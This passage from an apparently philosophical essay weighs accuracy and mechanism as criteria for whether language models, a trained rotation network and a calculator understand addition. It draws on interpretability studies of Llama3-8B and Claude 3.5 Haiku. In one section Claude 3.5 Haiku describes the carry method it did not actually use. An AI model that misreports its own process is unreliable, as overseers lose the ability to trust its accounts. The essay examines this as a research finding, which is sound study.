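To find these units, the researchers first located the parts of Llama3-8B that mattered for arithmetic. With everything else set to its average activity, the model kept 96 percent of its performance, measured by the score of the right answer. About 200 units in each of the later layers, or 1.5 percent of the total, were enough. A program then compared each important unit with a list of possible rules and matched 91 percent of the units to at least one rule.

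A rule counted as a match for a unit if it predicted at least 60 percent of the sums that activated the unit, which means many of the rules fit loosely. The researchers also included only sums that the models got right, so the 96 percent figure doesn't show whether the models' mistakes come from the same rules.

The two accounts probably conflict less than their titles suggest. A unit that is active whenever a sum ends in 5 follows a small rule, but it could equally be responding to one position on the circle of ten. A unit for results between 150 and 180 could be responding to a stretch of the line. Nikankin and colleagues accept that repeating patterns matter but consider them only part of the mechanism. The remaining disagreement is about whether the pieces amount to one method. As with Othello-GPT's local rules, it seems more useful to ask whether the pieces together produce the right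 answer to new questions.

### How Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku, the Anthropic model from the pre-eclampsia experiment, adds 36 and 59. The model used two paths at the same time. One estimated the size of the answer. Internal features for "something near 36" and "something near 60" led to a feature for sums near 92. The other worked out the last digit. A feature for adding a number that ends in 6 to one that ends in 9 led to a feature for sums that end in 5. Together, the two results give 95, the number near 92 that ends in 5.

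This combination always works if the estimate is less than 5 out. If it is further out than that, the last digit will still be right but the answer will be wrong by a multiple of 10. But a child who forgets to carry the 1 in 36 + 59 gets 85, which is also wrong by 10, so a tester couldn't tell from that mistake alone whether the system had used columns or an estimate.

When the researchers asked the model how it got 95, it described the method that schools teach: add 6 and 9, carry the 1, and add the tens. They also traced this longer conversation and found the same two paths. According to the researchers, the model learned to explain addition by imitating explanations that people write, but it learned to add through adjustments that made its answers more accurate. An examiner who gave credit for the explanation, as Leyton-Brown and Shoham's scheme allows, would be crediting a procedure that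 the model had not used.

People sometimes do the same. To add 36 and 59, many adults would add 36 and 60 and take away 1, or guess the size of the answer and then fix the last digit. Someone who simply remembers that 6 + 9 is 15 might still say she added them. So neither mixed methods nor a wrong report can show that a system doesn't understand addition, unless we are willing to say the same about people.

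A person may still differ from a language model in an important way, because she can often carry out the method she describes. A woman who added by a trick but described another method can usually add two 30-digit numbers by the method she described, slowly and on paper. Although she misreported what she had just done, she described something she can do. Language models are worth testing in the same way, by giving them numbers too long for their usual method and checking whether they can add them by the method they claim to have used.

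### How much these accounts explain

The percentages in these studies are not comparable, and none of them is the share of answers for which researchers know how the model got there. Nanda and colleagues' 95 percent is a share of the variation in a network's scores. Kantamneni and Tegmark's 86 percent compares the effects of two changes to a model. Nikankin and colleagues' 96 percent is how much of the right answer's score remains after researchers switch off most of the model.

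There is no such figure for Claude 3.5 Haiku. Lindsey and colleagues say that their method gives them satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they try, and that even then it captures only a small part of what happens. The examples they published are ones where the method worked. They trace a more readable but imperfect copy of the model, then check the main steps by intervening on the model itself.

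Applying the mechanism criterion to a language model therefore means generalising from a few traced answers, much as applying the accuracy criterion means generalising from a sample of questions. The traced answers are also mostly easy ones. All of these models date from 2024 or earlier, and newer models may add differently. A model that writes out its working column by column, or passes the sum to a calculator program, uses a different method again.

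### Which method is the right one?

These studies suggest at least three ways to decide which process is the right kind.

People have no single method of addition that we could require a system to use. They add in columns, on an abacus, with their fingers, or by working out 36 + 59 as 36 + 60 minus 1. The rotation network uses none of these methods, yet it adds nearly every pair correctly. Denying that it understands addition because it works differently from us would be the kind of chauvinism Block warned against when he imagined his Martians.

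A demand that sounds stricter is that the method must be correct for every possible question. A table with 12,769 entries would meet this demand for the dial with 113 numbers, so it excludes too little there. For ordinary addition, the short book in Levesque's Summation Room would pass, since its method works for numbers of any length. The language models' methods might fail, because their spirals and ranges cover only numbers up to a certain size. For example, GPT-J's representation of numbers changes abruptly at 100. The demand may therefore be too strict for ordinary addition, since people also have limits, and someone who adds well has probably never finished a sum with a thousand digits.

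The most natural requirement is a method that works well beyond the examples the system learned from. Teachers test for this when they set sums that were not in the book. "Well beyond" is vague, but no vaguer than a pass mark. The memorising network fails because it does poorly on the 8,900 pairs it wasn't trained on, while the rotation network passes. Llama3.1-8B probably passes for two-digit numbers, although nobody knows how many of the 10,000 sums were in its training text.

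A defender of the accuracy criterion should be happy with this choice, because she can test it by asking new questions. Looking inside the system still helps, because a tester who knows the method knows which questions to ask, as with the clock that will fail in 2038. For a network that uses the Pizza method, she will try numbers on opposite sides of the dial. For a model that combines an estimate with a last digit, she will look for sums that are hard to estimate and check for answers that are wrong by 10.

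### Three levels of understanding

Beckmann and Queloz distinguish three levels of understanding, each with its own internal mechanisms. They think it is a mistake to look for a single verdict on whether a system understands.

In conceptual understanding, one internal feature unites many appearances of the same thing. For example, a feature in Claude 3 Sonnet for the Golden Gate Bridge responded to pictures of the bridge and to descriptions of it in different languages. When researchers raised the feature's activation to ten times its usual maximum, the model described itself as the bridge. In state-of-the-world understanding, a model connects such features into facts, such as that Marie Curie was a physicist, or tracks facts as they change, as Othello-GPT does with the board. A model reaches the highest level, principled understanding, when it replaces a collection of facts with a compact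 procedure that produces them all. The main example is the rotation network.

Claude 3.5 Haiku does well on the conceptual level. Its feature for adding numbers that end in 6 and 9 was active in many texts that contained no plus sign. In a table of astronomical observations, one period began at minute 6 and the earlier ones had lasted 38 or 39 minutes, so the next number, the minute it ended, was likely to be 45. In another text, the model had to give the year of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. Volume 1 came out in 1960, so the year is 1959 + 36, or 1995. When Lindsey and colleagues replaced the feature with one for adding two numbers that end in 9, the model's answer changed to 1998, as expected, since 9 + 9 ends in 8.

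The middle level doesn't fit addition well, because it concerns facts that could have been otherwise, and 6 + 9 must equal 15. The closest equivalent is the model's memorised table of one-digit sums, which it uses much as it uses facts about Marie Curie.

Beckmann and Queloz argue that the rotation network belongs at the highest level because it relies on true geometrical relationships, unifies thousands of separate sums, needs less storage than a list, and gets new sums right. They conclude that it meets the main conditions philosophers have set for explanatory understanding. Hills's is one of the conditions they cite, but of the abilities she lists, the network has only something like the ability to draw the right conclusion in a similar case. It can't explain why 55 + 71 equals 71 + 55, and no one can ask it what would happen if the dial had 114 numbers, a question that a person who understood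 the dial would find easy.

They partly accept this. They call the network's grasp of the principle "crystallized" because training fixed it and the network can't adapt to a new problem, though it can handle new pairs of numbers. This is a large concession, because they say coping with new circumstances is one of the things that distinguish understanding from knowing facts.

They are more convincing when they suggest asking which kind of mechanism does a particular job, instead of how much language models in general understand. Claude 3.5 Haiku's addition is a good example, since the model looks up 6 + 9, estimates the size of the answer, and combines the two results. But they go too far when they present the studies of addition in language models as showing the same kind of general procedure as the rotation network. One of those studies, by Nikankin and colleagues, concluded that the models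 have no such procedure.

### The pocket calculator

A calculator adds by a compact method that rests on true relationships between digits, needs no stored answers, and is correct for every number the calculator can display. It also makes fewer mistakes than any of the language models. Yet few people would say that a calculator understands addition, as it would if the right mechanism were enough for understanding.

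How a system acquired its method does not seem to determine whether it understands addition, so it is not enough to reply that engineers designed the calculator's method whereas the rotation network discovered its own. If someone copied all the network's settings into a second, untrained network, the two would work in exactly the same way, and it would be strange to say that only the original understood addition. Block similarly noted that his conversation machine would be no more intelligent if its list had arisen by accident.

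Beckmann and Queloz could reply that principled understanding needs the levels below it, and that a calculator has no concepts. But the rotation network seems to have none either, beyond the positions of 113 symbols on its dials. It has never had to count anything, and it couldn't apply its method to hours or apples. So we should probably conclude either that both the calculator and the network understand a very small subject, or that neither understands addition.

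Most obviously, the calculator cannot tell when a problem calls for addition. Someone has to read that Anna had 36 stamps and was given 59 more, decide to add, and press the keys. That person also has to notice that "Anna has 36 stamps, 59 fewer than Ben" calls for addition if the question is how many Ben has, despite the word "fewer". A child who could add any two numbers but never knew when to would not understand addition very well.

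The case for understanding is stronger for Claude 3.5 Haiku than for the calculator, because nobody told the model to add when it supplied the year for *Polymer*. It can also use a sum as a step in a larger calculation: given (4 + 5) × 3, it represented the 9 internally and answered 27. A defender of the accuracy criterion can point out that anyone can test these abilities with a wider range of questions. A defender of the mechanism criterion can reply that no set of answers could have shown that the same internal feature was active in both the plain sum and the journal reference. Lindsey and colleagues leave open how the model recognises that a reference calls for addition.
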